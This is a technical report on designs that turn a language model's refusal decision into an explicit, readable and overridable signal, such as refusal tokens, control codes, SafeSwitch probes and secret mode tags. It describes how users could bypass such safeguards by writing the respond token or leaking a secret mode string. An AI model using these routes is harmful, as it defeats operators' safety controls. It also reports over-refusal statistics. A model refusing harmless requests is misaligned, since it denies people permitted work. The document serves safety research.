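# Making refusal a readable and overridable variable in language models

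## How models learn to refuse, and what a separate variable would add

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers also train chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked is called a refusal. In most chat models, the decision to refuse comes from the same billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that produce the rest of the reply, and no single number records it. Several research groups have built models with a separate variable for this decision. The operator (whoever runs the model) can read the variable before the answer appears and can also set it by hand.

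### How a model produces text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) describes how a model processes them. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a small model of the LLaMA-7B class, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs another of the same length, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Within a layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small network then reworks each vector separately.

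After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A model generates a refusal in this same way, with "I'm sorry" becoming a likely opening and the rest of the sentence following token by token. No term in the formula stands for "refuse" or "answer".

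### Three ways to train refusal

After pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text, a model only continues documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about executive orders, a treaty on plant varieties and stray web metadata. Later training stages turn such a model into an assistant and introduce refusal.

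Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with the replies the developer wants. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token in those replies, by minimising $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. To teach refusal, the developer adds harmful prompts paired with refusals. A few hundred such examples can be enough. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. When the refusals took the usual form, an apology followed by a reason, the model complied with only 2% of the harmful questions in each of two test sets.

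Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People judge which of two replies is better, and a second model, the reward model, learns to turn such judgments into a score $r(x, y)$. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model's weights towards replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

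Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the judges prefer a refusal over an answer that gives dangerous instructions, refusals score higher on similar prompts and become more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from the same comparisons but drops the reward model. For a preferred reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, it minimises

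$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one does. In safety data the preferred reply is typically the refusal.

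RLHF uses an explicit number, the reward, to score finished replies during training, but the chat model doesn't use it when answering users. The lasting result of all three methods is a changed set of weights. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) writes this as $y = M(x; \theta')$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply, and the safety training is somewhere in the weights $\theta'$. This report calls the approach weight-based safety training.

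### The Python process, and how researchers count refusals

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, the question "How can I kill a Python process?" contains the word "kill" but is about stopping a running computer program. Lambert reproduces an exchange from late 2023 in which Anthropic's Claude 2.1 responded to nearly the same question with an apology and a statement that it should not recommend ways of harming processes.

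The standard test for over-refusal is *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023). They wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with a harmless second meaning or a figure of speech ("kill time"). Others apply an alarming verb to a harmless target, such as weeds, or set the act inside a video game. The remaining types cover definitions, historical events, nonsensical discrimination, and questions about the private details of public or fictional figures. The researchers also made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The unsafe set is smaller because in the discrimination and privacy types one unsafe prompt serves as the contrast to two safe ones.

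Röttger and colleagues sorted replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where a model first objects and then helps anyway. With its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The researchers attributed this to overfitting on words, since a word like "killing" may come to trigger refusal by itself if it appeared mostly in harmful contexts during safety training. They could not check this directly because Llama 2's training data is not public.

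Kim and Kim's experiment supports the idea better because they kept the 256 harmful requests fixed and varied only the form of the refusals. When each refusal opened with a stock apology, the Llama model complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. Compliance rose to 71% when the apology was removed and only the explanation left, and to 80% when the explanation named the specific act. The drawback was a small rise in compliance with one of the two harmful sets, from 2% to 6% and 5% respectively. The stock apology had apparently encouraged the model to react to surface wording, although nobody had written or intended such a rule.

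Over-refusal still occurs, though Lambert reports that it has become less prominent since 2023. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of 60 trials with benign prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. These trials used only twelve prompts, run five times each, in a field where caution is understandable, so the results are weak evidence about everyday use.

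Researchers usually measure how a model handles harmful prompts by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, so a lower ASR is safer. The name comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, but researchers also report an ASR for harmful questions asked plainly. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero and be useless, so an ASR means little without an over-refusal figure.

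Both measures also depend on the judge. For Llama 2's replies to the safe XSTest prompts, human annotators counted 59.6% as full or partial refusals. A program that looked for stock phrases at the start of the reply counted 48.4%, and GPT-4 counted 36%. The program also mistook the start of a helpful GPT-4 reply, "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", for a refusal. Gaps of a few points between papers that use different judges are therefore weak evidence. XSTest is also limited to single English questions, and Röttger and colleagues stress that failing a prompt type reveals a weakness but passing does not establish a general strength.

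### What the operator cannot do

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant and the assistant refuses the Python question. The company would like to know why, and to let this one answer through. In *Safe Transformer*, which puts the decision to refuse into a single bit, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) argue that weight-based training allows neither, because it spreads what the model has learned about safety across billions of parameters, with no clear place to look or intervene. This somewhat overstates the difficulty of looking, since Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, survey ways of finding safety-related directions in hidden states after training.

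The company could retrain the model to change how often it refuses. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure: change the share of refusals in the fine-tuning data, train again, measure the refusal rate, and repeat until it is acceptable. This takes a lot of compute even for one rate, and can become intractable when a developer wants separate rates for several kinds of request or when customers want different settings. Retraining also changes the model's behaviour more generally, when the company wanted to change only one decision.

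The operator could instead change the prompt, which is much cheaper but imprecise. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%. The model then explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but still refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers. Adding a safety prompt to a Mistral model raised full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%, and the model still fully complied with seven unsafe prompts. Better prompts and newer models may well do better. But a prompt is still more text for the model to process, and the operator can see its effect only in the reply.

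*Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* argues that standard training relies on the model learning to judge safety implicitly, and that competing training objectives then dilute whatever safety signal it has learned. If so, a separate variable should make refusals more reliable under attack, even if no one reads it.

### Why not a filter?

An alternative is to leave the language model unchanged and add a second model. Lambert notes that modern chat applications already do this, using classifiers such as Llama Guard and WildGuard to check prompts and replies. *Safety Context Injection* describes a variant in which the second model blocks clearly dangerous requests and passes the others to the language model with a safety note attached.

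A filter gives a definite verdict that an operator can log, and a developer can replace the filter when new attacks appear without changing the language model's weights. But if the filter passes the Python question, the language model may still refuse to answer for reasons the filter's output doesn't show, and overruling the filter won't prevent that refusal. Feng and colleagues object that filtering separates safety from generation, so the constraints on a model may not match what it has learned. This objection concerns design and doesn't show that filters work worse in practice. An operator who only wants to block bad requests may need nothing more than a filter.

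### Four questions for every design

The designs that follow all aim at an explicit safety signal, a named quantity in the model or its output that states the refuse-or-answer judgment. Such a signal is readable if an operator can inspect it and its value predicts what the model will do. It is overridable if an operator can set it by hand and the model's behaviour follows. Whether a given design achieves this comes down to four questions:

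1. Does the signal's value predict the behaviour?
2. Does setting the signal change the behaviour?
3. Does the rest of the model's ability survive?
4. How many refusals remain when the signal is at "answer"?

A hidden state that predicts refusal does not necessarily control it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example of this difference. Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, predicts refusals accurately, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $y$ is whether the model refuses. Some earlier layer might still be driving both $h$ and the refusal, in which case editing $h$ would not affect the refusal. To test this, researchers have to replace $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary refusal rate.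 Even a clear effect supports a claim only about the conditions of the test. It does not establish that the signal is the model's only route to refusal, or that it will keep working against new jailbreaks.

Controlling a model's behaviour can also make its output worse. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) compared four methods of reading and editing hidden states and found that the edits often made the output less coherent, so much that simple prompting worked better. *RealControlBench* (2026) argues that a high score on the target behaviour is not by itself evidence of successful steering. For example, a model that produces only gibberish has an attack success rate of zero. A design therefore also needs to be tested on ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics or general knowledge, and compared with the original model.

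Remaining refusals, those that still occur with the signal set to "answer", are the hardest part of an override. An operator can easily force any system to refuse by printing a fixed sentence in place of the reply. Forcing an answer is harder when the design starts from a chat model whose weights already produce refusals, because adding the variable does not remove the earlier training. Even for a model that learned its signal and its refusals together, Jain and colleagues caution that the text after the signal is not guaranteed to match it, and they had a separate model judge the replies rather than rely on the signal.

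If the model still refuses when the signal is at "answer", whether that is a problem depends on the prompt. A refusal to explain how to kill a Python process means the override has failed. But many operators would welcome a refusal to explain how to kill a person, because the old training then corrects for a mistake in the signal. XSTest has separate sets of safe and unsafe prompts, so evaluators can count these cases separately.

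## Writing the decision as a token before the answer, 2019 to 2024

A language model predicts one token at a time, so the simplest way to give the refusal decision its own variable is to make it a token. The model needs no new layers. Developers add a tag to the training text, and the trained model assigns the tag a probability. An operator can read that probability or write the tag in by hand.

### Control codes

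The technique is older than today's chat models. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text. Each training sequence began with a control code, a tag for the kind of text that followed, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. For a code $c$, the model learns

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

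This is the ordinary next-token formula with the code as an extra condition. The code comes first in the sequence, so every later token can attend to it.

Keskar and colleagues showed the code's effect by changing it while keeping the prompt fixed. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a weeping spider under the horror code, and about a satisfied customer, with a rating of 4.0, under the reviews code. It continued "My neighbor is" with a complaint about a jerk under the relationships code and a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under the legal code. These samples illustrate the control but don't measure how often it works.

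A control code works in manual mode, where the operator sets the signal, rather than automatic mode, where the model would compute it from the prompt. CTRL can rank the codes by how likely each makes a given text, which suggests where the text came from, but it doesn't choose a code before writing.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used tags to grade text rather than to name its source. A reward model scored the training text, and the language model learned to predict tokens conditional on those scores. Of the five training objectives they compared, conditioning on scores gave the best trade-off between following human preferences and keeping the model's abilities.

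In *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), each sentence or line gets a "good" token if its score reaches a threshold $t$ and a "bad" token otherwise. To add these tokens to an existing model, the developer initializes each one's vector to the average of the other tokens' vectors plus a little random noise. In the tests on toxicity and personal information, the researchers set the probability of both tokens to zero during generation so the model couldn't relabel its own text partway through.

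### A marker that the model writes itself

William_S (2023), in *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, proposed a tag for refusal in particular. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 19 January 2023, when developers were training chat models to meet harmful requests with an elaborate apology. William_S suggested training the model to write a fixed marker first and the apology after it. The provider would strip the marker out before the user saw the reply. This would allow an operator to do several things:

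- Measure the chance of a refusal before any reply exists. If the marker is several tokens long, its probability is the product of theirs.
- Refuse whenever that probability is high enough. A model that samples its replies and refuses a request with probability 99% will still answer about 100 of every 10,000 such requests. A fixed threshold removes this element of luck.
- Log requests that had a high probability of refusal but got an answer anyway.
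- Suppress the marker to override the refusal, either to test what the model is capable of or to serve trusted users doing defensive work.

The drawback is that anyone with unfiltered access to the model could disable refusals more easily. As a remedy, William_S suggested also training the model to refuse some important requests without the marker. Let $s$ be the probability of the marker and $q$ the probability of a refusal when the marker is absent. If a refusal always follows the marker, then

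$$p(\text{refusal}) = s + (1 - s)\,q \geq s$$

so the marker's probability is only a lower bound on the chance of refusal. The extra protection has a cost for the legitimate operator, because $q$ is the rate of remaining refusals. A developer who raises $q$ to guard against misuse of the model also weakens the override.

The post also sketches a version with two markers, one for refusals that are mostly about politeness and one for requests that could cause serious harm. The operator might refuse when the probability of the politeness marker is above 50%, or when that of the serious-harm marker is above 1%. William_S reported no experiments. One commenter, eva_, doubted that trained refusals were worth reinforcing while users could get around them by rephrasing, but agreed that users should be told explicitly when a refusal had been triggered.

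### Measuring refusal without a special token

An operator can estimate the probability of refusal in an ordinary chat model too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) does so by adding up the probabilities of a hand-made set $\mathcal{S}$ of refusal openings:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The set includes phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm not able". The sum misses refusals that open differently, and a phrase in the set may also open a helpful reply.

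*Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) replaced the list with a simple classifier trained on the probabilities of every possible first token. The classifier assigns each chat to a class based on its three nearest neighbours. On about 3,000 chats, it separated refusals, ordinary conversation, greetings and thanks with 99.5% accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B and 97.4% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o's interface provided only the top 20 tokens.

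These were easy cases. The requests in the refusal class were openly harmful, and the researchers labeled them by type without checking what each model replied. Prompts like the Python question would be a harder test. Still, the result means that a refusal can be read early without a special token. The token adds a definite place to intervene. In an ordinary model, the decision is spread over many possible openings, so an operator who blocks "I'm sorry" may get "Unfortunately" instead.

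### How Refusal Tokens works

Jain and colleagues built and tested a model with such a marker in December 2024. They trained it on data in which every refusal began with a new refuse token and every answer began with a new respond token. The Python question would get the respond token followed by an explanation, and a request for help killing a person would get the refuse token followed by a refusal.

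Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Writing $r$ for the token and $y$ for the reply, the loss on one example splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(r \mid x) \; - \; \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})$$

The left-hand term trains the model to classify the prompt. The sum trains it to write a reply that fits the token, as CTRL writes text to fit its code. The same token therefore works whether the model chooses it (automatic mode) or the operator does (manual mode).

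When a prompt arrives, the model computes the probability of the refuse token and the operator compares it with a threshold $T$:

$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) > T$$

The reply starts with the refuse token if the inequality holds and with the respond token otherwise. When the two tokens' probabilities sum to 1, $T = 0.5$ selects the more likely one. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals without changing the weights.

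Choosing $T$ also takes little compute. In the sweep Kainan and Zychlinski describe, the operator runs each test prompt through the model once, records the probability, and can then work out which prompts the model would refuse at any threshold. Changing the refusal rate doesn't require retraining.

### Categories and borderline examples

A single refuse token treats all refusals alike, but a company may want its assistant to be strict about crime and relaxed about questions with no settled answer. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained a version with five refuse tokens, one for each category in CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline and similar ones it should answer. The categories are:

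- requests that raise safety concerns
- incomplete requests, such as those that leave out needed information or rest on a false assumption
- unsupported requests, which need something the model can't do
- indeterminate requests, which have no settled answer
- humanizing requests, which treat the model as if it had a body or a personal life.

Jain and colleagues used $T = 0.1$ as a case study. With a single refusal token, the model then refuses whenever that token's probability reaches 10%, whatever the request is about. It refuses more of the requests it should decline, but also more of those it should answer. With category tokens, the operator can lower the threshold for safety alone.

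The same threshold can lead to different decisions in the two versions, though. Suppose a prompt has an 8% chance of the safety token and a 7% chance of the unsupported token. A model with one refuse token might give that token 15% and refuse at $T = 0.1$, but a model with category tokens answers if the operator applies 0.1 to each category.

The categories also seem to be represented inside the network. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that Alagharu and colleagues (2026) found separable directions for different kinds of refusal in the hidden states of a model trained with category tokens.

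CoCoNot's borderline harmless examples guard against the overfitting to particular words that Röttger and colleagues suspected in Llama 2. These examples resemble requests the model should decline, but their replies begin with the respond token. A model that relies on the word "kill" to decide when to refuse gets them wrong during training, and the loss pushes it towards a finer distinction.

### What the tests found

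Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on CoCoNot and UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary conversations. They tested it on 1,379 queries, some of which called for a refusal and some for an answer.

Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were right) with recall (the share of requests calling for a refusal that got one) and equals 1 for a perfect model. Adding refusal tokens raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940, while the rate of wrongful refusals fell from 0.182 to 0.133. F1 would have fallen if the model had missed one more warranted refusal for each wrongful refusal it avoided, so the tokens seem to have made the decision somewhat better as well as adjustable. The model with tokens was also more consistent, at 87% against 81%.

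These gains are modest and come from a small model. The test also covers much more than dangerous requests, so a model can raise its score by declining harmless ones, such as a request to describe its childhood. The figures are therefore little evidence of how well the design would resist jailbreaks.

A further question is whether the token's probability can be taken at face value. If it is well calibrated, then among prompts with a refusal probability near 0.1, about one in ten really should get a refusal. Jain and colleagues measured the calibration error, which is usually calculated by sorting prompts into groups by probability and averaging the gaps:

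$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - f_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ prompts fall in group $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average probability of refusal, and $f_b$ is the share that should be refused. An operator who picks $T$ from a sweep over labelled prompts can tolerate poor calibration, because the sweep shows the effect of each threshold. Someone reading a single probability in a log cannot check it this way.

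### Does the reply match the token?

Jain and colleagues also counted how often the text after the token agreed with it. The counts cover 1,371 of the 1,379 queries:

| Token at the start of the reply | Model refused | Model answered | Reply matched the token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse | 1,019 | 29 | 97.2% |
| Respond | 46 | 277 | 85.8% |

Overall, the token predicted the reply in 1,296 of 1,371 cases, or 94.5%. Always guessing "refusal" would have been right 77.7% of the time, because most of the queries led to refusals. The token is clearly informative, but it is much more reliable when it indicates a refusal. After a respond token, about one in seven replies was still a refusal.

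Those 46 replies are remaining refusals, the $q$ in the formula above. The model produced them even though it had learned the token and the refusals in the same round of fine-tuning. Some may have been sensible corrections of a wrong token, and the counts alone don't distinguish these from failures.

The table is also better evidence about reading the token than about overriding it. In automatic mode, the model mostly writes the respond token for prompts it is inclined to answer. An operator uses the override on prompts where the model would have written the refuse token. After a forced respond token, the model could refuse those prompts more often than one time in seven.

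In a separate test on time-related questions, Jain and colleagues had the model decline questions about events too recent for its training data while still answering similar questions within its knowledge. No threshold they tried brought the rate of wrongful refusals below about 0.35.

The threshold decides only which token starts the reply, so a floor like this could arise in two ways. The model may give the refuse token such a high probability on some answerable questions that it exceeds even a high threshold. The operator could avoid these refusals by always writing the respond token. Or the model may begin with the respond token and then refuse in the text that follows, which no setting of $T$ can prevent. The 46 mismatches on the main test show that such refusals happen. To reduce them, an operator would need better training data or another round of training, which the token was meant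 to avoid.

### Later tokens

The refuse token comes before the reply, so it can reflect only the prompt. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained models to write a warning token at any point in a harmful reply. Their loss raises the probability of the warning token in harmful text, keeps the text after the token close to what the original model would have written, and keeps replies to harmless prompts unchanged. The token therefore flags a harmful reply without turning it into a refusal, and the provider has to decide what to do with the flag.

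Xhonneux and colleagues set thresholds of 0.001 for their Llama and Phi models and 0.01 for Mistral. With cut-offs that low, the token's probability is clearly not the chance that a reply is harmful, and each model needs its own setting. They also describe a second way to adjust such a token, which is to add a constant $b$ to its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. For a plain choice between a refuse and a respond token, this is equivalent to the threshold

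$$T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{b}}$$

so a bias of about 2.2 has the same effect as $T = 0.1$.

Xhonneux and colleagues doubt that a refuse token makes a model safer under attack. They expect the design of Jain and colleagues, which puts the token only in front of refusals, to be about as robust as standard safety training. They did not test that exact design, since their comparison model put the warning token at the first position of harmful replies. But their argument is plausible, because Jain and colleagues' model still learns to map harmful prompts to refusals, with one extra token at the front.

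Other researchers have gone back to control codes that the operator sets. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a provider to be able to switch on rules for some users, such as no discussion of betting or alcohol with minors. They froze the model's weights and trained a few vectors for each rule. The provider puts the vectors for the active rules in front of the prompt. Training rewarded a fixed refusal on prompts that broke an active rule, and kept the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts close to those without the vectors.

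With one rule active and five learned vectors per rule, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.8% of the prompts it should have refused and 4.3% of those it shouldn't have. The rates were 99.4% and 7.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 76.7% and 10.2% with a written instruction in the prompt. With four rules active, the success rate fell to 44.5% for the written instruction and reached 100% for the learned vectors. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

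Because the weights never change, removing the vectors restores the original model exactly, with no refusals left over from the new rules. Any refusals from the model's earlier training remain. Peng and colleagues chose test prompts that mainstream models answer by default, so their results don't show whether such vectors could override those earlier refusals. The vectors also give the operator nothing to read, because the provider decides which rules apply.

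### Keeping the token away from users

Every design in which the reply follows a token has the same weakness, because the model conditions on the token regardless of who wrote it. If users could write the respond token, they would be making the decision that the operator meant to control. Jain and colleagues therefore require that users be unable to write it, and William_S had set the same condition in 2023. The provider has to filter the token out of users' messages and remove it from the replies they see.

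*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) adds secrecy to the mode tags. Its training data contain a reply to each prompt in each of three modes, and each mode's tag is a random string that works like a password. The server inserts the string into the system prompt, where users can't see it. Secrecy is especially important here because one mode is meant to stay closed to the public, and a leaked string would give users access to it.

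Filtering and secrecy both depend on the provider running the model, because anyone who downloads the weights controls all the input text, including special tokens. The Safe Transformer's counterpart to the refuse token is a safety bit between the network's layers. Users cannot type it, but someone with the weights could still set it.

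## Detectors that switch refusal on during generation, 2025 to 2026

A refuse token works only in a model trained to write it. Other designs leave the chat model's weights unchanged and attach a detector that monitors the model as it processes a prompt or writes a reply. The detector's output serves as the explicit safety signal, and when it crosses a threshold, the system changes how the model picks its next tokens to make a refusal likely.

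### How SafeSwitch works

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, describe a system of this kind, which they first released in February 2025. It adds two probes and an alternative output layer to an ordinary chat model, and handles a prompt in four steps:

1. The model processes the prompt. A harm probe reads the hidden state of the last prompt token and estimates the probability that the request is harmful.
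2. The model generates three tokens. A compliance probe then reads the hidden state and estimates the probability that the model will do what the user asked.
3. The system multiplies the two estimates:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}}(x) = p_{\text{harmful}}(x) \times p_{\text{comply}}(x)$$

4. If $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is above 0.5, the system switches on a "refusal head", which makes refusals more likely. Otherwise the model continues as usual.

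The two probes read at different moments because they use different information. Whether a request is harmful depends only on the prompt, and the harm probe became less accurate once the model had started its reply. The compliance probe was more accurate by then, since the first few tokens are good evidence of how the reply will continue. Reading after five tokens instead of three added little accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

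The probes are small networks with fewer than a million parameters. Han and colleagues trained the harm probe on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a test set covering 45 types of unsafe instruction, and on harmless counterparts written by GPT-4o. Each counterpart kept the sentence structure of the original, to stop the probe from relying on style. For example, a request about poisoning a neighbour's dog became one about desserts for a party. For the compliance probe, a separate model judged whether each reply complied.

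The refusal head works on the output layer, a matrix $T$ that converts the last hidden state $H_L$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the first version of the paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), the head is a second matrix $T_R$ that the system adds to $T$:

$$P(\text{next token}) = \begin{cases} \text{softmax}\left((T + T_R)H_L\right) & \text{if } p_{\text{unsafe}} > 0.5 \\ \text{softmax}\left(T H_L\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

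In the revised version, the head replaces $T$ outright, which has the same effect if the replacement equals $T + T_R$. Han and colleagues trained only the head, changing less than 6% of the model's parameters, on refusals that GPT-4o had written with reasons. The training also changed the style of the refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share that gave a reason rose from 33% to 70%.

### What the signal predicts

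If the harm probe scores a request 0.9 and the compliance probe scores it 0.4, their product, $p_{\text{unsafe}}$, is 0.36 and the switch stays off. The request is almost certainly harmful, but SafeSwitch leaves the reply to the original model because it will probably refuse anyway. $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ therefore estimates how likely the model is to give a harmful answer, not whether it should refuse.

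Multiplying the two estimates makes the signal harder to read. The Python question might score 0.1 for harm and 0.9 for compliance, while a request for help with a murder might score 0.9 and 0.1. Both products are 0.09. An operator who logs only $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ can't tell a harmless request from a harmful one that the model is about to refuse, so the log should include both estimates.

Multiplying the two estimates also makes the switch less likely to turn on. Neither estimate can be more than 1, so both must exceed 0.5 for the product to exceed 0.5, and even two estimates of 0.7 give only 0.49. Han and colleagues note that users can change the threshold to make the model more or less cautious.

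### Tests on four models

After three tokens had been generated, the combined probes predicted harmful answers with an F1 score above 0.90 for Llama-3.1-8B and above 0.87 for the other three models. In tests before generation began, a single probe trained directly to predict harmful answers scored at least four points lower than the combined probes.

The table gives results for the whole system. "Never" is the original model, "triggered" is SafeSwitch, and "always" is the model with the refusal head applied to every prompt. A higher over-refusal score means the model correctly handles more prompts that sound alarming but are safe. AlpacaEval compares a model's replies to ordinary instructions with GPT-4's.

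| Model | Refusal head | Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench (%) | Over-refusal score (higher is better) | AlpacaEval (higher is better) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Never | 58.11 | 73.5 | 32.58 |
| | Triggered | 6.56 | 62.5 | 30.60 |
| | Always | 2.33 | 36.5 | 17.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Never | 72.56 | 70.5 | 37.88 |
| | Triggered | 11.11 | 61.5 | 34.88 |
| | Always | 2.78 | 40.5 | 20.09 |
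| Yi-1.5-9B | Never | 71.78 | 74.0 | 28.60 |
| | Triggered | 9.00 | 54.0 | 26.98 |
| | Always | 2.00 | 30.0 | 16.11 |
| Ministral-8B | Never | 80.89 | 79.0 | 37.69 |
| | Triggered | 7.56 | 55.5 | 32.17 |
| | Always | 0.78 | 2.0 | 3.55 |

SafeSwitch prevented most of the harmful answers in every model, and scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. Over-refusal rose by 9 to 23.5 points. For Llama, a safety instruction in the prompt increased over-refusal almost as much (a score of 63.5), and harmful compliance was still 49.44%.

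Han and colleagues also compared SafeSwitch with Circuit Breaker, a form of weight-based safety training, using the same training data. The Llama model with Circuit Breaker complied with 25.00% of the SORRY-Bench requests and scored slightly better on AlpacaEval, at 31.14. The paper gives no over-refusal score for Circuit Breaker, so the comparison doesn't show which method refuses more harmless requests.

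The SORRY-Bench figures probably overstate the system's performance, because the probes and the refusal head were both trained on that benchmark's requests. SORRY-Bench also counts some fairly mild behaviour as unsafe, such as giving financial or legal advice. The revised paper attributes the over-refusal scores to XSTest, but a score of 73.5% isn't possible on XSTest's 250 safe prompts if each one is marked right or wrong. The scores may come from a subset, so it's safer not to compare them with other XSTest results.

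Most of the extra over-refusal seems to come from the probes. Averaged across models, they raised false alarms on 21.4% of the over-refusal prompts, compared with 2.6% on SORRY-Bench and 1.1% on TriviaQA. The false alarms included "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?" and a question about bombing a base in the video game Battlefield 3. The probes read hidden states instead of words, but they still have the problem that Röttger and colleagues found in Llama 2.

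### Setting the switch by hand

The "always" and "never" rows also show what happens when an operator overrides the probes. Keeping the refusal head on is equivalent to setting the signal to "refuse". This removes nearly all harmful compliance, but the models still answer many safe prompts. Llama's over-refusal score stays at 36.5, and its TriviaQA score falls only from 68.10 to 66.90. In Llama, the head makes refusal more likely but doesn't force it, and whether the model refuses still depends heavily on the prompt. Ministral comes closer to refusing everything, with an over-refusal score of 2.0 and a drop on TriviaQA from 58.40 to 25.05.

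Keeping the head off corresponds to "answer". Like removing MOSAIC's vectors, this restores the original model exactly, including every refusal it had learned. With the head off, the four models still fail on 21% to 29.5% of the over-refusal prompts. An operator can use SafeSwitch only to add refusals or take back the ones it added, so if the original model refuses the Python question, no setting will make it answer.

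### Requests outside the training data

Han and colleagues also trained refusal heads on requests from a single benchmark, either SORRY-Bench or TrustLLM, and conclude that the heads generalize well. The Llama results support this. A head trained only on TrustLLM cut harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench from 58.11% to 29.56%, and one trained only on SORRY-Bench cut it on TrustLLM from 19.19% to 8.93%.

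The results for the other models are more mixed. In Qwen, the head trained on TrustLLM reduced SORRY-Bench compliance only from 72.56% to 52.11%. In Yi, the head trained on SORRY-Bench hardly changed the TrustLLM result, from 36.80% to 34.28%. A Yi head trained on TrustLLM itself also scored 34.28%, so a mismatch between training and test requests can't explain the small change. A head trained on both benchmarks reached 9.53%, so the single-benchmark heads may have done worse partly because they had less training data.

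These experiments vary only the head, since the probes were trained on SORRY-Bench in every case. Four other safety benchmarks test the whole system on less familiar requests. On these, Llama's rate of harmful compliance fell from 4–12.8% to 0–4.2%. This is encouraging, but the original model already refused most of the requests.

### Disagreement with a safety expert

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, replaced the probes with a second language model. Their method, NGSD (Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding), runs a small "expert" with extra safety training alongside the main model. For Llama-3.1-8B the expert is a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. At each token, the system measures how far the main model's probabilities $p_b$ differ from the expert's $p_e$:

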